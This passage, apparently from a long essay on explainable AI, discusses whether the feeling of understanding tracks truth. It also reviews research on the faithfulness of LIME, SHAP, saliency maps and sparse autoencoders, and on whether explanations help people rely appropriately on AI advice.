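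Trout's complaint is mostly fair. In his original paper he did write of genuine and counterfeit understanding, and he described understanding as a cluster of intellectual virtues. But he also wrote that "there is no substitute for simply being (approximately) right", and he postponed his positive account. De Regt and Ylikoski both took him for an enemy of understanding.

Newman thinks Trout's and de Regt's accounts both fail. A novice could memorise the law of refraction, the conditions in a raincloud and the conclusion that a rainbow appears. On Newman's reading, this novice meets Trout's conditions but still doesn't understand rainbows, though Trout might reply that the novice lacks the related knowledge. Against de Regt, Newman describes someone who can follow another person's derivation of why a plane stays up but is hopeless at producing one. It would be harsh to say that this person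 understands nothing.

De Regt and Trout still disagree about whether understanding requires truth. An astronomer could use Ptolemy's system to predict where a planet would appear, so de Regt may have to credit that astronomer with some understanding of the heavens. Under Trout's conditions, a belief that the sun circles the earth can't be part of genuine understanding, however useful it is.

Trout and his critic de Regt agree, though, that feeling one understands something is not evidence that one does. De Regt and colleagues report his view that "the phenomenology of understanding has no epistemic function". Trout judges an explanation by whether it is true and de Regt by what a person can do with it, so neither relies on how satisfied that person feels.

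### Grimm on when the feeling might be reliable

Grimm (2005) challenges Trout more directly in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*. He thinks people have a distinct ability to see what depends on what, and that the sense of understanding comes with using it. He says that calling this ability unreliable because alchemists misused it is like calling human eyesight unreliable because people with cataracts see badly. Even Ptolemy must have been right about most things. Presumably he could tell that a fire wouldn't catch because the wood was wet, or that a horse was limping because it had fallen.

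Grimm also cites experiments. Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed young children a machine that lit up and played music when some objects were put in it but not others. Children as young as two quickly worked out which objects set it off. Mark Steyvers and his colleagues showed adults three imaginary aliens and asked which was reading the others' minds. Adults did well when they could only watch how the aliens' thoughts changed together, and much better when they could change an alien's thoughts and see what followed.

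These results are encouraging evidence that people can find causes, but weaker evidence about the feeling of having found the right explanation. To show that this feeling is reliable, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how sure they felt, and to find that they felt surer when they were right.

Grimm doesn't conclude that people are simply reliable, because the experiments removed one of the main sources of error. Nobody has firm prior beliefs about musical boxes or telepathic aliens. In ordinary life people do have such beliefs, so they refuse to consider causes they think impossible, then favour the remaining ones that fit what they already accept. For example, an atheist and a believer might both read of a careful trial in which patients recovered after nuns far away had prayed for them. The believer might take the result seriously, while the atheist might assume that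 something went wrong with the study. One of them is badly mistaken about many things, but they can't work out which one from how right each explanation feels.

So Grimm calls the ability *conditionally reliable*. It works well if a person's background beliefs are true, if she has plenty of varied evidence, and if she uses the evidence honestly. He imagines someone who tests a cold remedy on 100 people, sees them all recover within a week and credits the remedy, though colds clear up in that time anyway. Paracelsus may have made the same mistake with his universal medicine. He pointed to his cures, but in the claim Trout quotes, he doesn't say what happened to similar patients who never took it.

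This is the most useful position in the debate because it explains both the successes and the failures. If an explanation feels right because it fits what a person already believes, the feeling is mainly a sign of that fit. It can be a sign of truth only if those beliefs were already true.

Trout thinks this makes the feeling unnecessary, because if it is reliable only when one has a good theory, one could rely on the theory instead. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the computer scientist cited earlier) gives one answer. As de Regt and colleagues describe it, he thinks scientists use the feeling to choose the "loveliest" of several explanations, often for reasons they can't put into words. Similarly, a good chess player prefers one move before she can say why. That would make the feeling a fair guide to which explanation to examine first, though someone would still have to examine it.

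### A signal to stop looking

The feeling of understanding may do the most harm by making people stop looking for other explanations. Trout suggests that it works as a *stopping rule* in this way. Ptolemy, for example, declared further questions about falling objects pointless.

Ylikoski relays Keil's view that the feeling of understanding is useful because it gives people a rough signal that they know enough to get on with things. Without one, they could spend an enormous amount of time trying to understand even a simple device completely, which might be impossible. Most people who drive, for example, don't need to know how brake pads grip.

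But C. Thi Nguyen argues in "The Seductions of Clarity" that others can exploit this way of saving effort, because people take a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop inquiring. Even intelligent, diligent people are vulnerable, since they have limited time and must decide when to stop before they have checked everything. They can't base that decision on how well they actually understand, because measuring that would take the inquiry they are trying to cut short. They go by a feeling instead, so anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can control when they stop.

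A false sense of understanding is worse than an ordinary error because it discourages the checks that would expose the mistake. If a salesman misstates the price of a car, the buyer may catch the error when she reads the contract. But she may not read it if he has made her feel that everything in it is already clear. By the same reasoning, people may be least inclined to check the explanations that most need checking.

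Honest explanations can also give people a feeling of clarity, so this argument is no reason to prefer obscure ones. But it does undermine the idea that clarity alone shows an explanation is good. How far to trust the feeling also depends on the explainer's motives, because someone with a product or a theory to sell has an interest in seeming clear.

### What it would take for the feeling to track truth

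Experts have more true background beliefs, but that isn't enough to prevent misplaced confidence, as the overconfident physicists and economists show. Ylikoski thinks scientists may be *more* exposed to it than ordinary people in one respect. Participants in Keil's experiments could compare their answers with an expert's, but at the frontier of research nobody has the expert answer yet. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialities, and they can't tell from their own sense of understanding whether those colleagues understand their part.

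Feedback may matter more. A person who blames wet wood for a failed fire can try dry wood and know within minutes whether she was right. If this happens often enough, she may learn which of her hunches to trust. Trout mentions a 1987 study in which researchers eliminated overconfidence by giving people a rigorous schedule of specially prepared feedback. He finds no comfort in this because hardly anyone who explains things for a living gets such training, but the study does show that overconfidence isn't a fixed part of human nature.

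Much of the feedback that people do get is misleading. Trout's best example is the job interview. Simple statistical rules predict applicants' performance better than experts who have interviewed them, and unstructured interviews make the experts' predictions worse. Yet interviewers still believe they can judge applicants well, partly because they see how the people they chose turned out but never how the rejected applicants would have done. Years of experience can therefore leave their confidence as unreliable as it was at the start.

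People can also make up for poor feedback. Ylikoski suggests that they might judge their own understanding better if they made their explanations explicit and did so more often, since this would address two of the causes that Keil identified. He is cautious because nobody had tested the idea when he wrote, and research on reading suggests that people don't easily learn to judge how well they have understood a text. De Regt and colleagues mention remedies that don't rely on the individual, such as peer review, which exposes one person's insight to other people's criticism, and computer simulations, which can show what would follow if an explanation were true.

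All of these conditions depend on what the feeling is about. A doctor may have accurate beliefs about sepsis and, over the years, learn from many patients whether her diagnoses were right. That could make her a good judge of whether an explanation of an *illness* is correct. But an explanation of a model's score is about the model, and her medical knowledge only helps her judge what a sensible model should have used. She will often find out whether the patient had sepsis, but rarely whether the reasons on the screen produced the score, so her sense that they did has little chance to improve with experience.

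## How an explanation can convince people and misdescribe the model

The way software produces the reasons on the doctor's screen helps explain how they could mislead her. LIME, the method that exposed the snow in the wolf photographs, is a good example because it is popular and its steps are simple.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Suppose a model reads film reviews and estimates the chance that each one is favourable. It gives the two-word review "not bad" a score of 80%. LIME would explain the score in four steps:

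1. It makes altered copies of the review by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
3. It fits a simple model to these scores, usually one that adds up a weight for each word. Copies close to the original count for more.
4. It shows the user the words with the largest weights.

With a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal like this:

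explanation = the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², summed over the altered copies z

Here f(z) is the original model's score for a copy, g(z) is the simple model's score for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original review. So L penalizes differences between the two models' scores, especially on copies similar to the original review. The other term, Ω, penalizes complexity. In the text experiments it was infinite for any simple model that used more than a set number of words, which kept the explanations short.

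Neither term refers to how the original model arrives at its scores. The table gives an example using "not bad", with invented model scores. Its last column shows the best fit if all four copies count equally.

| Words kept | Model's score | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 80% | 57.5% |
| "not" | 30% | 52.5% |
| "bad" | 10% | 32.5% |
| neither | 50% | 27.5% |

"Not" and "bad" each lower the score when they appear alone, and only the combination raises it. The simple model can't represent this because it just adds up weights. It starts at 27.5% and adds 25 points for "not" and 5 for "bad", so a user would wrongly conclude that each word raises the score.

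Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model is complicated even close to the case in question. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. That would reveal the problem here, because the simple model is off by 22.5 points on every copy.

Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that LIME can explain a prediction only in the terms someone has chosen for it. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no set of highlighted patches can explain that. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the random choice of copies as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, though Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to it.

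### A loan model that uses only postcodes

An explanation can fit a model's decisions well and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a bank's loan model uses only an applicant's postcode, approving everyone in the north of a city and rejecting everyone in the south. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 live in each half. In the north, 475 of them earn more than £30,000, compared with 25 in the south.

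An analyst who doesn't know how the model works tries to explain it with a rule about income. Her rule, "approve anyone who earns more than £30,000", agrees with the model on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, but the model doesn't base those decisions on income.

Rudin's example of a rule based on race had the same structure, except that the false explanation made that model look worse than it was, while here it makes the model look better. Most people think a lender should consider income, and many would object to one that judged applicants by their address, so the false explanation would probably win the bank more trust than the true one.

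The explanation would also fail the people who most need it. The rule gets 50 applicants wrong, including 25 well-paid southerners whom the bank rejected and who have the strongest grounds for complaint. Even where the rule agrees with the model, it is a bad guide for applicants. A southerner on £25,000 might hear that her income was too low, spend two years finding a better job, and be rejected again.

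LIME could make this mistake, depending on how the analyst sets it up. If it changed income and postcode separately, it would show that income made no difference. But she might leave postcode off the list of possible reasons and use real applicants' records as the altered copies to make them realistic. Postcode would then change along with income, and LIME would attribute the postcode's effect to income.

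In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The bank example shows how this assumption can be wrong. If every northerner earned more than £30,000 and every southerner earned less, the analyst's rule would match the model's decision on every applicant but still misdescribe how the model made it.

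### Testing an explanation by changing the input

The obvious way to test the analyst's rule is to change an applicant's income, leave the postcode alone and run the model again. If the decision never changes, income wasn't the reason.

Researchers have built general tests on this idea. They delete the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or they keep only those parts and see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg note that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. Suppose another bank rejects anyone who lives in the south or has an unpaid debt. If an applicant has both, deleting either fact changes nothing, because the other is enough to reject her. An accurate explanation that listed only her postcode would fail the test. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem in a rival method that removed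 words one at a time. It did badly on decision trees because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

Other tests check whether an explanation stays the same when the input and output barely change. These can catch an erratic method, but the analyst's rule would pass easily because it gives the same false reason to everyone in the same position.

A more direct test uses a model whose reasons are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews and limited them to ten words per review. LIME consistently found more than 90% of the words that the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME can be faithful to simple models. It is weaker evidence about the complicated ones that people need LIME for, since nobody has an answer key for those. (One can also test whether people who have seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs,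 which a later section covers.)

### Testing an explanation by changing the model

One can also test an explanation by damaging the model, because an account of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test *saliency maps*, images that highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's output. They observed that visual appeal had often guided researchers in designing such methods.

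The team took a network that recognised objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until nothing it had learned remained. Some maps changed a great deal, including the simplest kind, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. But the maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided GradCAM, hardly changed.

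Integrated Gradients, a popular method that gives each pixel a positive or negative score, had mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost as soon as the randomising began. But a viewer could still make out the bird in the map for a bird photograph after the team had randomised several blocks of layers.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels on the training images, so a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". The network could only memorise these labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. Yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake some of the resulting maps for legitimate ones.

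The maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any network. This may explain why the maps are convincing. A viewer expects a network that recognises birds to respond to the bird, so anything that outlines the bird will satisfy her.

The test's result depends on the choice of images, though, because a sound map and a useless one may both highlight the only object in a picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with more than one object and trained networks to respond to a particular one. Guided backpropagation passed this test. Its original failure therefore doesn't prove that its maps are always unrelated to what the network has learned, but it does show that a sensible-looking map of a bird is poor evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

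### What a feature's credit can't show

Methods that divide credit among a model's inputs, including SHAP, the method in the sepsis example, have a different problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP's credits can be useless for working out what the model would do if an input were different, which is a common reason people use them.

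Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. First, the credits must add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for a set of reference cases. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's credit must be the same as if it were the model's only input.

A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose two loan models score applicants on income alone, and a third of the reference applicants earn each of these amounts:

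| Income | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 20% | 70% |
| £40,000 | 60% | 60% |
| £50,000 | 70% | 20% |

Both models have an average score of 50% and give an applicant on £40,000 a score of 60%. Income is the only input, so it gets credit for the whole difference, which is +10 points in both cases. But if she earned £10,000 more, her score would rise to 70% under model A and fall to 20% under model B, as it might in a scheme for people on low incomes. She can't tell from the credit of +10 which model she is dealing with.

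The theorem shows that this happens very generally. For any two ways a model might behave near a particular case, such as rising or falling with income, there is a model of each kind with exactly the same credit for that input. This holds if the family of models is flexible enough and some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood of that case. Any rule for reading the answer from the credits must then treat both models alike. In the worst case, its success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

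The credits correctly divide up the difference from the average, which depends partly on cases far from the applicant's. But it is a mistake to read them as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a paper on clinical trials. The paper took credits close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

A worst-case theorem might not matter much for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the credits showed which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, could do better on simple tables of data, but none of the methods did better on images.

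The researchers recommend a cruder approach: deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with different inputs. This check would have exposed the bank's postcode model, but the rejected applicant can't do it herself because she doesn't have the model.

### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 people who build models for a living at a large technology company. The participants used explanation tools on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used the kind of readable model Caruana had used for pneumonia.

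The researchers had built in common problems for participants to find. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This made 38-year-olds look unusually likely to be high earners. The explanations showed this spike accurately, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

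Their reasons for trusting the tools often had little to do with the explanations. Several were reassured because the tools were public and widely used, and one supposed that SHAP "must be doing something right".

The team then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the real explanations. The others saw explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

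| Participants' judgement | Effect of scrambling the explanations |
|---|---|
| The explanations are reasonable | No significant difference |
| The model is reasonable | Significantly lower |
| The model is ready to use | No significant difference |

By the odds formula from the beginning, the first row means participants' confidence was almost no evidence that an explanation was faithful. The second row is more encouraging because scrambling made participants doubt the model more. But few people mentioned any suspicions, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as fit to use. One participant who had seen the scrambled version explained that it made sense for a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job to have a high income.

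The participants were answering an online survey for a $20 gift card, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, and they couldn't explore the data themselves. More experienced participants were also less easily misled. But the task was close to their jobs and they could consult a tutorial on the tool, advantages that a doctor given a sepsis alert doesn't have.

### Meanings inside the network

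Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face the same problem with their own explanations. They often take a single *neuron*, one of the units in a network, and look for the sentences that activate it most strongly. If these sentences are all about music, the researchers can easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the neuron detects music.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. Neurons appeared to have clear meanings, but the same neurons appeared to mean something else when the researchers used sentences from a different dataset. They called this an *interpretability illusion*. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

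The illusion is easy to fall for because every dataset has some sentences that activate a neuron most, and people are good at finding something that a few sentences have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test each interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly followed this advice by using a varied collection of text and focusing on neurons that help predict one particular next word. The paper says this may avoid the illusion, but it examined only the inputs that activated each neuron most.

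Many researchers have since turned from neurons to *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the activity in one layer of a model as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or *feature*, will correspond to something the model has learned, such as a concept. There can be tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and describe what they share. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to identify other places where the feature is active.

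In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the saliency tests to this method. They replaced the learned weights of language models of various sizes with random numbers, which left the models unable to do anything useful with language. But features from the random models often got description scores similar to those from the trained ones. The scores overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and differed more in small models.

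Most of the random model's features seemed to respond to one word or a few, so a description such as "active on the word *bridge*" could be accurate. But a clear description doesn't show that the model had learned the concept, because the pattern might come from the text itself. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

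Other measures are better at telling trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that features from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random one on most measures that compare features with known labels. They did only slightly better on the automated score for readable descriptions, so that score was poor at detecting a real difference between the models.

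A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. It held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the features were used to make targeted changes to a model's behaviour, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

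The restricted versions could still learn a good deal, so their success doesn't show that trained features are meaningless. A second experiment is more damaging because the researchers knew the right answer. They made artificial data by combining features from a list of 3,200, then tested whether autoencoders could recover those features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. As with the bank's postcode model, an explanation could match much of what it was supposed to explain and still get most of the underlying causes wrong.

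### When a false explanation is good enough

Rejecting every explanation that isn't completely accurate would be unreasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn", since any summary of a complicated model loses information. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends methods such as LIME on similar grounds. Critics say these methods produce mere rationalisations, because the simple model works differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely use *idealisations*, deliberate distortions that make a subject easier to understand. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but it helps people understand why a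 sealed container of gas can burst when it gets hot. If LIME's simple models work this way, they can give people real understanding without being perfectly accurate.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an explanation must copy the model exactly. But some idealisations are bad, as Sullivan (2024) shows in *SIDEs* with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The Dutch health institute later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what was wrong with the nitrogen model.

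The trouble seems to be that the nitrogen model was wrong about who was responsible for the pollution, which was what people wanted to know. The gas law's falsehoods make little difference to most questions about pressure, and chemists know that it becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. For Fleisher's defence to work, an explanation's errors must not affect the answer to the user's question, and someone must have checked roughly where the explanation stops being reliable. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract that defends the same view, says that explanation models serve as idealisations "when things go well".

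The same explanation can meet this standard for one person and fail it for another. The bank's finance department could use the analyst's income rule to forecast how many loans the bank will approve next year, as long as the link between income and postcode holds. The rule is useless to the rejected southerner, who wants to know why the bank turned her down, even though she might find it as convincing as the finance department does.

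## Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

Even a completely faithful explanation is not much use to a doctor if it leads her to accept false alarms as readily as real ones. She needs *discrimination*, here meaning the ability to tell a model's right outputs from its wrong ones. With perfect discrimination, she could achieve *appropriate reliance*, following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is *overreliance*.

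Researchers have tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, mostly by paying members of the public to do small online tasks with advice from an AI. They can ask participants how much they trust the AI, count how often participants follow its advice, or count how often the final decisions are right. None of these numbers measures how well participants tell good advice from bad, and a trust rating is only a rough guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI agreed with its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement.

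### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a more direct measure. Participants first decide alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. The researchers leave out cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether someone who keeps her answer then is relying on the AI or on herself. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right in each remaining case. That gives two rates:

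switching rate = how often a person who started wrong switches to the AI's right answer

holding rate = how often a person who started right keeps her answer against the AI's wrong one

The paper calls the score for switching to the AI's answer relative AI reliance, and the score for holding to one's own answer relative self-reliance. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% for switching and 0% for holding.

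Suppose a doctor and the sepsis model disagree about 60 patients at each of two hospitals. At hospital A, the model is right in 40 cases and the doctor in 20. At hospital B, the model is right in 20 cases and the doctor in 40. At both hospitals, when the model is right, adding an explanation raises the share of cases in which the doctor switches to its answer from 50% to 75%. When the doctor is right, it lowers the share in which she keeps her own answer from 70% to 45%.

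| Hospital | Explanation? | Rightly switches | Rightly holds firm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 20 of 40 | 14 of 20 | 34 |
| A | Yes | 30 of 40 | 9 of 20 | 39 |
| B | No | 10 of 20 | 28 of 40 | 38 |
| B | Yes | 15 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 33 |

At hospital A, the explanation leads to five more correct decisions, although the number of errors the doctor accepts from the model also rises, from 6 to 11. At hospital B, the same explanation costs five correct decisions:

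change in correct decisions = (change in switching rate × cases where only the model was right) + (change in holding rate × cases where only the doctor was right)

hospital A: 0.25 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = +5

hospital B: 0.25 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = −5

At both hospitals, the explanation made her more willing to follow the model but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Without it, she followed 50% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. With it, she followed 75% and 55%, so the gap stayed at 20 points. Whether following the model more often helps depends on who is usually right when they disagree, so a study that reports only accuracy can make the explanation look good or bad through the cases it uses.

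She would have done better by following the model every time at hospital A and ignoring it at hospital B, which would have given her 40 correct decisions at each. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone only if the person catches the AI's mistakes more often than she rejects its good advice. She doesn't meet this condition with the explanation at hospital A, where she catches nine mistakes and rejects ten pieces of good advice.

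### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues used their two rates in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a support vector machine, an older and fairly simple kind of classifier. Half the participants saw only its verdict, and the other half also saw LIME's explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the verdict. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews on which it was right half the time, so that participants would have plenty of wrong advice to reject.

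The table shows how often participants followed the advice when they had started with the opposite answer. The second row is 100% minus the holding rate.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Followed wrong advice | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Participants without explanations rejected right advice (first column) almost as often as wrong advice, so they seem to have been stubborn rather than able to tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues instead take this group's high holding rate (72%) to show that people could recognise wrong advice.

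The explanations may have helped a little, since the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice grew from about 1.5 points to about 8. But the increase in following right advice was borderline statistically significant, and the figures are too imprecise to rule out a real increase in following wrong advice. The task was also very hard. People's first answers were right about 55% of the time, not much better than guessing, so most probably knew too little about fake reviews to judge the classifier's reasons.

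Explanations changed what people did without changing how much they said they trusted the AI, so the trust ratings did not reflect these effects. Trust did predict behaviour in that participants with higher trust were more likely to switch to right advice and less likely to hold firm against wrong advice. A high rating was therefore a sign that someone would follow the AI, not that they could tell right advice from wrong.

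Other experiments have found a trade-off closer to the one in the hospital example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher switching rate than people whose explanations listed only the important features. But their holding rate was between 1% and 25% lower than that of people who saw no explanation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested newer explanations in ordinary language. Adding them raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper warns that this gain doesn't show that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. As at hospital A, people can score better by following an AI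 more often, as long as it is usually right.

### Explanations against a bare confidence score

Many earlier experiments had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful information.

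Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as the participants. Some of the 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The advice came from RoBERTa, an early language model that the team had trained for each task. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

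The team also made the comparison stricter by showing participants without explanations how confident the AI was in each answer, since most models can easily supply that figure. The others saw the same figure plus an explanation. For the reviews, either LIME or one of the researchers chose the text to highlight. For the logic questions, the researchers adapted short arguments from a test-preparation book.

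On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. When they also saw LIME's explanation of the answer, it was 88%. People also did better with the AI's help on the books and the logic questions, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

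Bansal and colleagues found that, on the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, people did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to most people, who may have learned from them to be wary of the AI.

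The researchers also tried to make the explanations more balanced. When the AI was unsure, the screen highlighted the best evidence both for and against its answer. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since rejecting an answer helps only if one can find a better one.

More participants found the AI's help useful when it came with balanced explanations written by a researcher than when it came with only a confidence figure, but the explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy. Among people who judged beer reviews, 70% found the help useful with the explanations and 57% with only the confidence figure. The shares were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. Anyone who chose between the designs by asking users would therefore have picked the explanations.

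### A model that hides nothing

These disappointing results might be due to LIME, which can misdescribe a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by using a model so simple that it needed no separate explanation, a linear regression that predicted the price of a New York flat by adding up a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Across four experiments, 3,800 people used its predictions to make their own estimates.

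Participants used a model with either two inputs or eight, and saw either its whole calculation or only its prediction. The predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the calculation with two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

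The experiment also included a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and took no account of how odd this combination was, so its price was far too high. People who were shown the calculation could see the cause of the mistake, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who were not shown it. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

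Here too, people's confidence in the model did not show how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input calculation were slightly more confident that the model was right than people who saw only the eight-input version's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

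People can therefore see how a model works and still miss when it fails. This is a problem for testing explanations with a *proxy task*, an easier substitute for a real decision, such as guessing the model's output. Such a test would have ranked the visible two-input calculation first without showing that people would miss the model's worst mistake. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of proxy tasks and extends it to people's own ratings, because neither reliably predicted how well people did when they made actual decisions with an AI. Bansal and colleagues cite this work as a reason to test actual decisions.

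### When the explanation makes checking easier

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the people who saw the calculation had too much to look at and missed the odd number of bathrooms. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual flats. With the note, people who saw the calculation corrected the model about as well as everyone else. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model. Those who then saw its calculation also corrected its mistakes better than people who had seen the calculation in the earlier experiments.

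Overreliance seems to come partly from the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explains such results by saying that people weigh the effort of thinking against what they stand to gain. For example, they will check an AI's draft of an email to their boss more carefully than its label for the mood of a tweet, because a mistake in the email could embarrass them.

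On this view, an explanation's value depends on what it saves a person from doing. If an AI adds up a restaurant bill and lists every dish and price, a diner can quickly spot a dish she never ordered, which would be hard from the total alone. Highlighted words in a beer review don't save the same kind of work, because the word "lovely" may count for nothing if the next sentence contradicts it. A careful reader still has to read the whole review, while a careless one may read less than she would have without the highlighting. Bansal and colleagues thought that readers could stop at a highlighted opening and miss a negative ending, which is the kind of early stop that Trout and Nguyen worry about.

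Whether an explanation helps can't depend only on how much effort checking takes, though. In the hotel experiment, people would have struggled to catch the classifier's mistakes however long they spent, because they couldn't recognise a fake review. An explanation that makes checking easier helps only people who can recognise a mistake.

### Better understanding and lower trust

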